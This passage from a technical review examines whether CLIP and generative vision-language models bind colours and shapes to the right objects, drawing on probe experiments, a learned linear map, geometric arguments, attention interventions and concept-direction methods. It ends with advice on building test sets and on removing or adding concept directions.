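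This is only an illustration, because real encoders need not represent a scene as the sum of its objects. In the two-picture test by Bhalla and colleagues, CLIP's embeddings added up only approximately. A model could also encode where each colour and shape is, and pair them by location.

### CLIP's difficulty with swapped captions

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues raised the problem for CLIP in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022). They compared pictures of two coloured solids with captions that each name one object. For a yellow sphere and a red cube, the captions might include "yellow sphere", which is correct, and "yellow cube", which combines the colour of one object with the shape of the other. Kang, Song and colleagues ran this benchmark, now called CLEVR-bind, on two versions of CLIP in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025). The models scored 22.2% and 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

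In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh criticize the use of captions that name only one object. Suppose a picture shows a yellow sphere and a cube of another color. They argue that "yellow cube" mentions a feature of each object, so a model trained to match whole pictures with captions could reasonably score it higher than "yellow sphere". This is debatable, since the picture contains no yellow cube, but such scoring could explain results below chance.

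They therefore gave CLIP two complete captions, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube", and checked which had the higher similarity to the picture. They used three sets of computer-generated pictures, each with two objects:

- **CLEVR** has three shapes in eight colours, which makes 192 two-object combinations.
- **PUG:SPAR** has 32 kinds of animal. The one on the left is always blue or covered in grass, and the one on the right is always red or made of stone.
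- **PUG:SPARE**, which the team built to remove this link between attribute and position, has 12 kinds of animal in eight colours.

CLIP chose the right caption in 50% to 58% of test cases, where guessing gives 50%. It behaved like a "bag-of-words" model, which treats a caption as an unordered collection of concepts.

### Both encoders keep the pairings

A failure to match pictures with captions could come from the image embedding, the text embedding or the comparison between them. To separate these possibilities, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on one kind of embedding at a time. Each probe predicts a property of one object, such as the cube's colour. Each two-object combination appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a probe can't succeed by memorising combinations.

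| Dataset | Image probe | Text probe | Matching with CLIP | Matching with an added linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The figures are test accuracies for CLIP ViT-L/14. The probes recover the pairings almost perfectly from either embedding, so CLIP's failure must lie mainly in how the two embeddings compare. The PUG:SPAR result is the least convincing because a probe could predict the animal's colour from its position.

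The team compares the probes with random guessing among the colours, which would be right 12% of the time on CLEVR and PUG:SPARE. A fairer baseline is a probe that can detect which colours are in the scene but not which object has which colour. On CLEVR, the two objects share a colour in one combination out of eight, so this probe would reach an accuracy of 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 0.56. On PUG:SPARE, where colours never repeat, it would reach 0.50. The actual probes' accuracies are still far higher.

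As a control, the team trained new CLIP encoders from random weights to report which colours were present without linking them to objects. Probes on CLEVR then reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. The image result supports the claim that CLIP's training preserved the pairings, but the text result is weaker evidence because the encoder kept much of the pairing information even though its training did not require it to link colours to objects. Captions list each colour next to its object, and almost any text encoder probably preserves some of this word order.

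With up to ten objects, the text probes stayed above 0.8, while the image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. This test is stricter because a scene can contain several cubes and the probe has to predict all their colours.

#### A search task with a loophole

Koishigarina and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could find a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The red sphere shares its colour with the cubes and its shape with the other spheres, so only the combination is unique. The classifier's accuracy stayed above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, while comparing images with captions gave accuracy at chance. They conclude that the image embedding must represent the pairing of colour and shape.

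However, an embedding that only counts features could also solve this task. Without the red sphere, every red object is a cube, so the number of red objects equals the number of cubes. With the red sphere, there is one more red object than there are cubes, and a linear classifier can detect the difference. This works in the worked example even with e = 0, if green replaces blue. The red cubes and green spheres have equal first and second coordinates, but the red sphere is at (1, −1). Swapped scenes rule out this solution because they match in the number of objects of each colour and each shape.

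### A linear map restores much of the match

CLIP can fail to match a picture to its caption even when both encoders represent the pairing, if they represent it along different directions. Suppose the image encoder uses the third coordinate of the example and the text encoder uses a fourth. The picture of the red cube and blue sphere is at (0, 0, 2e, 0), its caption at (0, 0, 0, 2e) and the swapped caption at (0, 0, 0, −2e). The picture has a dot product of zero with both captions, so CLIP can't choose between them. Applying a matrix that moves the captions' fourth coordinate to the third would give dot products of 4e² and −4e², so CLIP would choose the right caption.

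Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix, A, and left CLIP itself unchanged. The similarity between an image embedding v and a text embedding u becomes

v · (Au)

Training starts with A as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. It then raises the similarity of each picture to its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions, including versions with the attributes swapped. As the table shows, accuracy rose from roughly chance to at least 0.94. When the task was to pick the right caption from all those in the dataset, the success rate on PUG:SPARE rose from 6% to 90%.

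The probe weights support this explanation. Applying the map raised the cosine similarity between the image and text probes from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR and from 0.09 to 0.65 on PUG:SPARE.

#### Limits of the repair

The improvement depends on having seen each attribute-object pair in training. Lewis and colleagues held out whole pairs, so no training scene contained a brown cube, for example. On their split, the linear map scored 1.29%, and their fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.25%. When Koishigarina and colleagues rearranged the split so that every pair appeared somewhere in training, the map reached 94.3%. The near-zero scores on the first split suggest that both models learned to prefer familiar pairs over unfamiliar ones. The embeddings therefore contain usable pairings for "brown cube", but the map doesn't provide a general rule for combining "brown" with any shape.

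The gains on photographs were smaller. After training on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the map raised accuracy on a test of attributes from 0.63 to 0.69. On SugarCrepe, a test whose wrong captions are fluent and plausible, it raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74 when the wrong captions had swapped words.

Some of the gain on photographs may not come from binding. Shuffling nouns and adjectives to create wrong captions for training produced phrases like "a helmet man", which a model can learn to reject without using the image. A linear map could do this too, because CLIP's image embeddings share a large component, and a caption's similarity to that component can act as a plausibility score. This wouldn't work on the coloured solids and animals, because each caption is wrong for one scene and right for another.

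The map improved the matching of pairs but made CLIP somewhat worse at recognising single objects by name. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 0.56 to 0.46 when the team trained the map on COCO, and to 0.51 when they trained it on web captions. Linear probes on the image embeddings were unaffected, since the map changes only the text side.

### The argument that no ideal CLIP can exist

Kang and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They argue that a model cannot both represent basic content and bind attributes to objects if it represents images and texts as unit vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. They make similar arguments about spatial relations and negation.

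The argument about binding has three steps.

1. The embedding of a picture with objects x and y should be as similar as possible to the embeddings of x and y, and as dissimilar as possible to those of all other objects. If the embeddings of all objects sum to about zero, the best position is the normalised sum of x and y.
2. Giving x the attribute a should move its embedding only slightly, in the direction of the text embedding of a. If a is equally compatible with x and y, as "red" is with a car and a ball, the move is the same for both.
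3. Adding the two modified objects gives the same result whichever object has which attribute.

The last step repeats the calculation for exactly additive objects. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumptions that put every embedding at that position, especially that a scene is exactly the sum of its objects and that an attribute moves every object in the same direction.

These assumptions are stronger than the requirements that Kang and colleagues set for an ideal model. For basic content, they require only that some similarities be greater than others. For instance, a picture of a cat and a dog must be more similar to "cat" than to "horse". Such inequalities still hold after a small enough change to the embeddings, so one can start from a space that meets them and move the two swapped scenes slightly apart, bringing their cosine similarity below 1 as binding requires. The requirements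 for content and binding, as stated, are therefore compatible. The impossibility comes from requiring each scene to be in the best possible position according to the first step.

Kang and colleagues also add random noise to the embeddings and find that the cosine similarity between swapped scenes stays close to 1. But the embeddings still differ slightly, and a probe or a linear map can use that difference if it is consistent.

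#### Whether the two results conflict

The geometric result depends on a condition that the probes show CLIP doesn't meet. If swapped scenes had the same image embedding, no probe could reach 0.95 on PUG:SPARE. The two papers do conflict, however, on whether CLIP's embeddings can be fixed in practice. Kang and colleagues say that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting them can't supply the missing properties, but a linear map, which is a form of re-projection, restored most of the binding on two-object scenes.

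Their own test of this claim used spatial relations instead of binding. They fine-tuned CLIP on synthetic pictures and separately trained a small network to score its embeddings. On What'sUp, a spatial-relations test where chance is 25%, the two attempts scored 25.5% and 25.4%. Koishigarina and colleagues raised CLIP's score from 31% to 54% by training their map on half of that dataset and testing it on the other half. Training and testing on the same dataset is easier than transferring from synthetic pictures, so both results could be right.

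The geometric argument is still a useful warning about crowded scenes, because all the objects share the length of a single vector, which leaves less for each pairing. Kang and colleagues found that the more labelled objects a COCO photograph contains, the less similar its embedding is to the name of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the similarity was no higher than for images of random noise.

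Their alternative keeps a vector for each image patch and each word, computes the cosine similarity between every patch and every word, and trains a small network to score the resulting grid. With CLIP ViT-B/16, this raised the CLEVR-bind score from 20.2% to 39.9%, which is still low. The improvement suggests that the patch vectors contain information about attribute-object pairings that the single-vector comparison misses.

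### What a linear probe can miss

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, give a definition of binding that doesn't depend on a particular probe. They describe each scene by two lists. The feature code F records which features are present, such as red, blue, cube and sphere. The object code O records which objects are present, such as a red cube. If Z is the model's representation, the binding information is the mutual information

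I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Knowing the objects determines the features, so one can subtract the part that features alone explain:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Suppose half the scenes in a dataset show a red cube with a blue sphere, and the other half show a blue cube with a red sphere. Both kinds of scene have the same features, so F gives no information about which one is shown, and one bit of uncertainty about the objects remains. In the worked example, the scene's embedding resolves that uncertainty for any nonzero e, but not at all when e = 0.

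To estimate the uncertainty H(O | Z), Huang and colleagues train a probe to predict the objects and measure its average cross-entropy. They prove that this cross-entropy equals the true uncertainty plus a penalty for the probe's mistakes, so a weak probe overestimates the uncertainty and underestimates the binding information.

A linear probe can miss all the information an embedding contains about which colour goes with which shape. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding is 1 if the object on the left is red and −1 if it is blue, and another is 1 if that object is a cube and −1 if it is a sphere. The object on the right always has the other colour and the other shape.

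| Left, right | Colour on left | Shape on left | Product | Is the cube red? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cube, blue sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| blue sphere, red cube | −1 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| blue cube, red sphere | −1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| red sphere, blue cube | 1 | −1 | −1 | no |

No weighted sum of the two coordinates gives the correct answer for all four scenes, but their product does. A quadratic probe would easily recover the pairing because it can use such products. Averaging the embeddings over positions to reduce noise would erase the pairing, because the first two rows cancel and so do the last two.

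Huang and colleagues studied vision transformers, which compute a vector for each image patch and one summary vector for the whole picture. They report that the summary vector contains less than half of the binding information, mostly in quadratic form. The patch vectors together contain almost all of it, and a simple attention-based probe can extract it. Since the original pixels also contain all the binding information, the patch result is notable mainly because such a simple probe is enough.

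These findings are compatible with the high accuracy of linear probes on CLIP, because naming one object's colour in a two-object scene is much easier than listing every object in a crowded one. But the findings do change how to interpret the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 as scenes become more crowded. CLIP's image embedding may lose the pairings, or it may keep some of them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Repeating the experiment with quadratic probes could help distinguish these explanations.

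### How generative models link features to objects

Two studies suggest that generative vision-language models, which don't have to compress a scene into one vector, use objects' locations to tell them apart.

#### Position as an index

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B completes a caption that describes all but one of the objects in a picture. At the last word of the prompt, the model's middle layers, around layer 19, mainly represented the missing object's position. The object's colour and shape became prominent later, in layers 23 to 27. The model therefore seems to work out where the missing object is, then use that location to retrieve its features. Assouel et al. call the model's representation of location a "position ID".

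To test this, they changed four different parts of the computation.

An attention head copies information between positions in the model's input. The team ran the model on two pictures with the same two objects in swapped places, and copied the output of individual heads from one run to the other. Copying the output of some heads in layers 18 to 21 made the model favour the wrong object, as expected if those heads carry an object's position. In a second test, the picture they copied from had a different object in the same place. Copying the output of heads in layers 21 to 27 then made the model favour that object's colour, which suggests that these heads carry an object's features.

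An attention head weights each image patch by comparing a "query" from the current word with a "key" from the patch. The team computed the average difference between the keys at two positions, then added it to the keys of one object's patches and subtracted it from the keys of the other's. When they asked for the colour of the first object, the model gave the colour of the second in 93% to 99% of cases. The change worked best in layers 21 to 28, which contain the heads that retrieve features. The index appears not to depend on what the object is, because the same average difference works for objects of any colour or shape.

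The value of an image patch is the information that an attention head copies once it has chosen that patch. Swapping the position part of these values in layers 5 to 15 also affected the answer. This fits an earlier step in which the model looks up the positions of objects that the text mentions.

The first three changes show how binding works when it succeeds, whereas the fourth, to the model's state at the last word, concerns errors. The model makes more mistakes when objects share colours and shapes, and its position IDs are less distinct in those scenes. The team replaced the last-word state at layer 18 with the average state from easier scenes in which the missing object was in the same place.

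| Grid of objects | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4×4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so poor position information causes some of the errors. But it also gave the model the missing object's location, because Assouel and colleagues used the correct position to choose the average. The experiment therefore doesn't explain why shared features weaken the position IDs, as they acknowledge.

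#### Similarity patterns and interference

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, asked whether the related model Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents objects compositionally or conjunctively. They made pictures of one coloured letter, using every combination of four colours and four letters in 81 positions. They averaged the vectors of the patch containing the letter and measured how similar the 16 combinations were.

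They compared the model's similarities with two ideal patterns. In the compositional pattern, a red T is moderately similar to a red L and to a green T. In the conjunctive pattern, it is similar only to itself. The correlation was 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

The two ideal patterns resemble each other because every combination is most similar to itself in both, so the second correlation does not by itself show a substantial conjunctive part. The first three rows of this table, calculated for this report, assume that the comparison includes each combination's similarity to itself.

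| Representation | Correlation with compositional pattern | Correlation with conjunctive pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fully additive | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Half additive, half conjunctive | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Fully conjunctive | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, as measured | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Qwen2.5-VL's patches seem to represent colour and shape mostly as separate parts. Their correlation of 0.93 with the compositional pattern would be weak evidence by itself, because a half-conjunctive representation would produce it too, but their correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern rules out such a large conjunctive part. LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 also matched the compositional pattern better than the conjunctive one (0.83 against 0.56, and 0.62 against 0.46), though less closely than Qwen2.5-VL did.

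Haputhanthri and colleagues propose that these shared parts cause binding errors. Green Ls and red Ts partly match the target and attract attention when the model is searching for a green T. In pictures with 50 objects, the model did attend more to objects that shared a feature with the target than to objects that shared none.

This measures attention but does not intervene on it. Attending to green letters and to Ts is also a sensible way to search for a green T, so the same pattern could occur when the model answers correctly. Stronger evidence would come from reducing attention to these similar objects and checking whether the model makes fewer errors.

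The paper's interventions instead concern how a model points at objects. One model, Molmo, learned to write the coordinates of each object before answering. When the team replaced Molmo's attention map for one object with its map for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates, especially when the replacement was in layer 19. The team found similar attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Preventing a few of those heads from attending to the image greatly reduced accuracy, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had little effect.

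The team also trained Qwen2.5-VL to point to objects one at a time. After training, the model's attention to similar objects fell, its attention to the target rose, and it could count more objects than it had seen in training. This is consistent with the interference explanation. But the training changed the whole model and made it describe every object in words, so lower interference is only one possible reason for the improvement.

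Together, the two studies suggest that a model can represent "red" and "cube" separately and still bind them by attaching both to the same location. The argument from sums doesn't apply, because the model never has to add all the objects into one vector.

### What a second object adds

Scenes with swapped attributes test whether a model represents which attribute belongs to which object, whereas a single-object scene only tests whether it represents the attribute and the object. If a model encodes a scene as a single vector by adding its objects together, and each object is exactly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, it would do perfectly on single coloured shapes and fail completely on swapped scenes. A model that represents only colour-shape combinations, and not colours and shapes separately, could do the reverse.

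For the same reason, failure on swapped scenes isn't evidence that a model lacks "red" or "cube". It is also weak evidence about an interpretability method that reports those two concepts, because a correct list of concepts would be the same for both scenes. To explain how a model distinguishes the scenes, a method has to report either conjunctive directions or the location of each concept.

### How to build swapped-attribute pairs

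Kang and colleagues built 2,701 such pairs from 3D models. One picture in each pair shows two different objects with different colours or sizes, and the other shows the same objects with those colours or sizes swapped. The following steps extend their design to avoid the problems described above.

1. Generate both pictures with the same program, and keep the objects' positions, the lighting and the background fixed. Use two different colours and two different shapes, so that the pictures contain exactly the same features.
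2. Add a mirrored version of each picture. Without it, a model could distinguish the pair by the colour on the left and ignore the shapes. Train probes on all four pictures together, and report separately how well a probe trained on one layout works on the other.
3. Choose attributes that suit both objects equally well, such as red and blue for a car and a ball. If a swap produces a blue banana, a model can reject the caption because it is implausible.
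4. Write each caption in both orders, for example "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue sphere and red cube", as Kang and colleagues did. The first colour in the caption then gives no clue.
5. Count a pair as correct only if each picture matches its own caption better than the swapped one. A model that always prefers the same caption scores 50% on single pictures but 0% on pairs. Random guessing scores 25% on pairs.
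6. Train linear and quadratic probes on the image and text embeddings separately, and compare them with a probe that knows only which features are present. This shows whether an encoder lacks the pairing or the comparison between encoders fails to use it.
7. Run the test twice, first with new scenes made from familiar pairs and then with some pairs, such as brown cubes, absent from all training scenes. The linear map's 94.3% and 1.29% show how different the two results can be.
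8. Photograph or render each of the four objects alone as well, and compute

   u(red cube) + u(blue sphere) − u(blue cube) − u(red sphere)

In the worked example this is (0, 0, 4e), which equals the difference between the two swapped scenes. If the measured difference between real scenes points in the same direction, the model probably separates them by the conjunctive part of each object. If the scenes differ clearly but in another direction, the model is probably using something else, such as position, in which case mirroring the pictures should change the direction of the difference.

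## Finding the cause of a mismatch

Suppose the direction a method returns for "red" has a cosine similarity of only 0.7 with the reference direction. The method may be wrong, but the reference, the labels or the model could also explain the gap. The table lists five possible causes and gives a test to distinguish each from the others.

| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
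| Correlated data | Recompute both directions from equal numbers of every combination | The mismatch disappears |
| Badly defined concept | Build one reference from each of several people's labels | The references disagree with one another |
| Method prefers another basis | Run the method on an exactly additive copy of the embeddings | The same mismatch appears in the copy |
| Conjunctive structure in the model | Compare R² on a balanced grid with its value after shuffling | R² is close to the shuffled value, and the remainder is the same in new photographs |
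| Missing information | Train linear and quadratic probes on the image embeddings | Both stay at chance |

A mismatch can have several causes at once, so the comparison needs repeating after each correction. It makes sense to check the data and labels first, because errors there distort the reference that the other tests rely on.

### Correlated combinations

Take the square from the earlier examples, with colour on the first axis and shape on the second, so that a red cube is at (1, 1) and a blue sphere at (−1, −1). A dataset contains 9 red cubes, 1 red sphere, 1 blue cube and 9 blue spheres. Plain averages over its pictures give

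"red" = [9 × (1, 1) + (1, −1)] / 10 = (1, 0.8)

"cube" = [9 × (1, 1) + (−1, 1)] / 10 = (0.8, 1)

The cosine between them is 1.6 / 1.64 = 0.98, although the true axes are perpendicular. Nine of the ten red objects are cubes, so the average for "red" is largely an average for "cube". Averaging each combination first, then giving the combinations equal weight, restores the axes:

"red" = [(1, 1) + (1, −1)] / 2 = (1, 0)

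"cube" = [(1, 1) + (−1, 1)] / 2 = (0, 1)

Using the plain averages would also favor the wrong method. On these twenty pictures, PCA returns the diagonal from the blue sphere to the red cube because the variance is 1.8 along that diagonal and 0.2 along the other.

| Direction found for "red" | Cosine with plain average | Cosine with balanced average |
|---|---|---|
| True colour axis, (1, 0) | 0.78 | 1 |
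| Diagonal, (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Balancing makes the average noisier. The single red sphere now counts as much as the nine red cubes together, so anything odd about that picture affects the reference more. If pictures vary equally within each combination, the balanced average for "red" has 2.8 times the variance of the plain one. Collecting more red spheres is the better remedy. If there are no red spheres, least squares can still separate colour from shape by assuming that the embeddings are additive, but the remaining three combinations are too few to test that assumption. If there are only red cubes and blue spheres, no calculation can separate colour from shape.

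Photographs of faces show the same effect. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari et al. (2025) estimated directions for the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA in two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", got similar directions. The team then adjusted all the directions jointly, penalizing overlap between them. This made the directions almost perpendicular. On average, they still detected their attributes nearly as well, but detection got worse for some attributes, most of all "young".

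Perpendicular directions can still be wrong. In the square, (1, 0.8) and (−0.8, 1) are perpendicular, but both mix colour with shape. The penalty would also hide a real overlap if the model represented two attributes along similar directions. Balanced pictures, where available, are safer because they don't fix the angle between directions in advance.

### Separating the other four causes

"Ripe" is harder to define than "red" because some pears are still green when ripe. If references built from two people's labels differ from each other as much as either differs from the method's direction, there is no clear mismatch to explain. A reference can also depend on unintended details. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that concept directions can depend on where the concept appears in the image, and that directions from different layers can be inconsistent. It also provides Elements, a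 synthetic dataset for building custom test sets to study these properties.

Some evidence suggests that CLIP may lack certain information. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP doesn't apply a colour word to a black, white or grey object when the background has a stronger colour, or to a black, white or grey background when the object does. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) compared heat maps for prompts such as "red object" and "small object" with the true positions of the objects. The maps were most accurate for colour, followed by shape and material, and least accurate for size and location. Both studies used text prompts, which can fail to reveal information that is in the image embedding. If probes trained on the embeddings of enough images also perform at chance, the most likely explanation is that the embeddings lack the information.

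A low R² can mean that the model has conjunctive structure, or only that each combination has too few photographs to average out the differences between them. Splitting each combination's photographs into two halves and computing the remainder (the part the fit leaves unexplained) separately for each half can distinguish these explanations. The remainder for "red cube" belongs to the combination if it points in the same direction in both halves, and is noise if the two remainders are unrelated.

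To find out whether the method is responsible, one can build a copy of the data without the conjunctive part:

copy = u₀ + u(red) + u(cube) + (picture − average of all red cubes)

The term in brackets preserves the variation between individual red cubes. In the copy, colour and shape are exactly additive, and nothing else changes. If the method still returns "red cube" on the copy, the model's conjunctive structure can't be the reason. A sparse autoencoder, for example, might return it because of its sparsity penalty. If the method returns "red" on the copy but "red cube" on the original, the conjunctive part matters.

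### Correlations in the model's own training data

Balancing the test pictures corrects the reference, but it doesn't change what the model learned from unbalanced training pictures. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder on fruit in unusual colours. Accuracy fell from 81% on ordinary pictures to 51% on these, and the model shifted towards "lemon" when shown a yellow aubergine. A direction for "yellow" that partly represents "lemon" could therefore describe such a model accurately.

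#### More pictures or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) examined how such mixtures depend on the training data. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to name two properties of a picture, such as colour and shape. Each property had n values, and each value appeared in k combinations during training. With n = 3 and k = 2, training covered six of the nine combinations. Accuracy was close to 100% on those six, but on the other three, accuracy for at least one property dropped sharply in every dataset. For coloured digits, digit accuracy fell by about 78%.

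The team then made the training set four times larger without adding combinations, using up to 30,000 pictures for two datasets and 120,000 for two others. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This experiment used k = 1, so each colour occurred with only one shape. A network can then name every colour in training correctly from the shape alone, and more pictures of the same kind don't correct this. The result shows that adding pictures of the same combinations doesn't make up for missing ones. It is weaker evidence about scaling in general, because larger web collections usually contain new combinations too.

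Adding combinations did help, in three rough stages:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of probes | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Additive structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | below 80% | chance | little |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | partial |
| Above 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8 |

The probes in the second column were trained on every combination, including those the network had not seen. In the middle stage they decoded each property perfectly, yet the network's own classifiers failed on many new combinations. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but it does not rule out conjunctive structure. The accuracies on unseen combinations are somewhat optimistic because the team used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

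Uselis and colleagues also prove that if embeddings are exactly additive and the vectors for the values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the rest. Subtracting the embedding of a red cube from that of a red sphere gives the difference between cube and sphere, which is the same for every colour. The combinations must also be connected through shared values. If red and blue occur only with cubes and spheres, and green and yellow only with cones and cylinders, the difference between the two groups could come from colour or from shape.

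When applied to pretrained encoders, this two-combination method exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one property in every dataset, but it never reached the perfect score that exact additivity would give. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. A method's failure to find "cube" in CLIP is therefore more likely to be due to the model than a failure to find "red" is.

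#### New attribute-object pairs in CLIP

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, tested CLIP models on adjective-noun pairs that were probably absent from their training data. They combined 140 adjectives with 1,000 ImageNet nouns and gave all 140,000 prompts to an image generator. People discarded pictures that didn't show both the object and the attribute. The team then removed every pair whose two words appeared together in a caption in any of four public collections, along with pictures that closely resembled one in those collections. The full version of ImageNet-AO consists of the remaining pictures, about 60,000 of them, which show 21,000 pairs such as "straw bathtub".

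Each model had to choose among all 21,000 pairs, so guessing would be right about 0.005% of the time. The last two columns below come from a separate experiment with Shapes3D, a set of rendered solids. For each property, Abbasi and colleagues found the 100 embedding coordinates that best identified it, then counted how many coordinates the properties shared. They then took two pictures that differed only in the object's colour and swapped the most important colour coordinates between the two embeddings until CLIP matched each picture to the other's colour.

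| Training data and image encoder | Accuracy on new pairs (%) | Coordinates in common | Coordinates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, ViT-L/14 | 64.6 | 2 | 40 |
| LAION, ViT-B/16 | 61.6 | 5 | 60 |
| LAION, ViT-B/32 | 61.1 | 7 | 90 |
| OpenAI, ViT-L/14 | 52.3 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI, ViT-B/16 | 49.2 | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI, ViT-B/32 | 47.1 | 6 | 30 |
| CC, ResNet-50 | 26.6 | 15 | 200 |
| YFCC, ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 21 | 250 |

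The accuracies are good evidence that the better models can combine familiar parts in new ways, at least when the picture has a single object and no binding is needed. The evidence is strongest for models trained on the public collections, because OpenAI's training data is private and nobody outside the company can check whether the pairs are new to its models.

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that models with higher accuracy need fewer swaps. This holds among the LAION models and among the OpenAI models, but not across the two groups. Every OpenAI model needs fewer swaps than every LAION model, despite lower accuracy, and the rank correlation across all eight models is only 0.36. Counting coordinates is also a doubtful way to measure structure, because rotating the image and text embeddings together can spread colour over many more coordinates without changing any prediction or R².

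The paper also explains why training on captions might separate attributes from objects in images. Contrastive training makes image embeddings informative about text embeddings, so if attributes and objects are independent in the text, they should tend towards independence in the images too. But words like "yellow" and "lemon" are correlated in real captions, and the argument is weakest for such pairs, which are also the most likely to cause a mismatch.

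### Reading a concept and encoding it

A linear probe can read redness perfectly from an embedding along a direction that the model doesn't use for redness. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, describe the reason with a simple model of an embedding:

x = αs + βd

Here α is the amount of the concept, such as redness, and s is the encoding direction, the direction in which the embedding x moves when redness changes. The other term covers everything else, such as brightness β along a direction d. A decoding direction w recovers α as the dot product w · x. This requires w · d = 0, so that brightness doesn't affect the result, and w · s = 1, so that the result equals α.

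Let s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1). Then x = (α + β, β), and w = (1, −1) recovers redness exactly, since w · x = (α + β) − β = α. The cosine between w and s is only 0.71. Now suppose the model's output is the second coordinate of x, so it depends on brightness but not on redness.

| Step added to the embedding | Change in redness | Change in brightness | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
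| w = (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Moving the embedding along the probe's redness direction also lowers brightness, and only brightness affects the output. A researcher who made this change would wrongly conclude that redness lowers the output. The model uses redness if a step along s changes its output. In CLIP, a step perpendicular to the embeddings of all the candidate prompts leaves their ranking the same, however well a probe can read that direction.

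Differences between averages estimate s, while probe weights estimate w. Neither method is always more reliable. In this example, the difference between averages recovers s as long as brightness is unrelated to redness. With the twenty correlated cubes and spheres, the difference for "red" is (1, 0.8), but a probe fitted by least squares returns the correct (1, 0). Both are worth computing on a balanced set of pictures.

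In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of direction in image classifiers. They inserted an artificial feature, such as a printed timestamp, into a picture and took the resulting change in the embedding as the true direction. In every layer of VGG16, differences between averages were closer to the true direction, while probe weights were better at separating pictures with and without the feature. Averages are therefore the better choice for changing a concept, and probes for detecting it.

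### Removing or adding a direction

To remove redness from an embedding, one can read its amount with w and subtract that amount along s:

x′ = x − (w · x)s

In the example, this leaves βd, so brightness is intact. The more common method, projecting the embedding onto the space perpendicular to s, leaves (0, β). The probe then gives a redness of −β, so some redness information remains in the embedding of every picture with nonzero brightness. Adding s multiplied by the difference between a chosen value and w · x sets redness to that value.

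The test is informative only if it measures shape as well as colour. For example, to turn the red cube at (1, 1) blue, we could subtract twice the biased "red" direction, (1, 0.8). This gives (−1, −0.6), which is close to the blue sphere. Subtracting twice the balanced direction instead gives (−1, 1), which is exactly the blue cube. Both results are blue, so checking only the colour would not show which direction was biased.

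Two controls help interpret the result. The first takes steps of the same length in random directions to measure how much change any disturbance of that size produces. The second compares the edited red-cube embedding with the embedding of a real blue cube to check whether the edit has produced an embedding the model could encounter.

#### Results in image classifiers and generators

Erogullari and colleagues found this kind of side effect with faces. When they added the "necktie" direction to an image generator's internal representation, the new pictures had neckties and also moustaches and glasses. The adjusted, nearly perpendicular direction added the necktie and changed the rest of the picture much less.

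They also tested removal on a classifier that detects blond hair. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others, so the classifier learned to rely on the timestamp. They also added a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction improved accuracy slightly when every test picture had a timestamp, but sharply reduced it on clean pictures. Removing the adjusted direction gave good accuracy on both.

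Pahde and colleagues ran a related test on skin-cancer classifiers that had learned to use a timestamp as a shortcut. Instead of deleting a direction, they trained each network further with a penalty for relying on it. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18:

| Direction penalised | Clean pictures | Timestamp on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Probe weights (support vector machine) | 0.82 | 0.59 |
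| Difference between averages | 0.76 | 0.73 |

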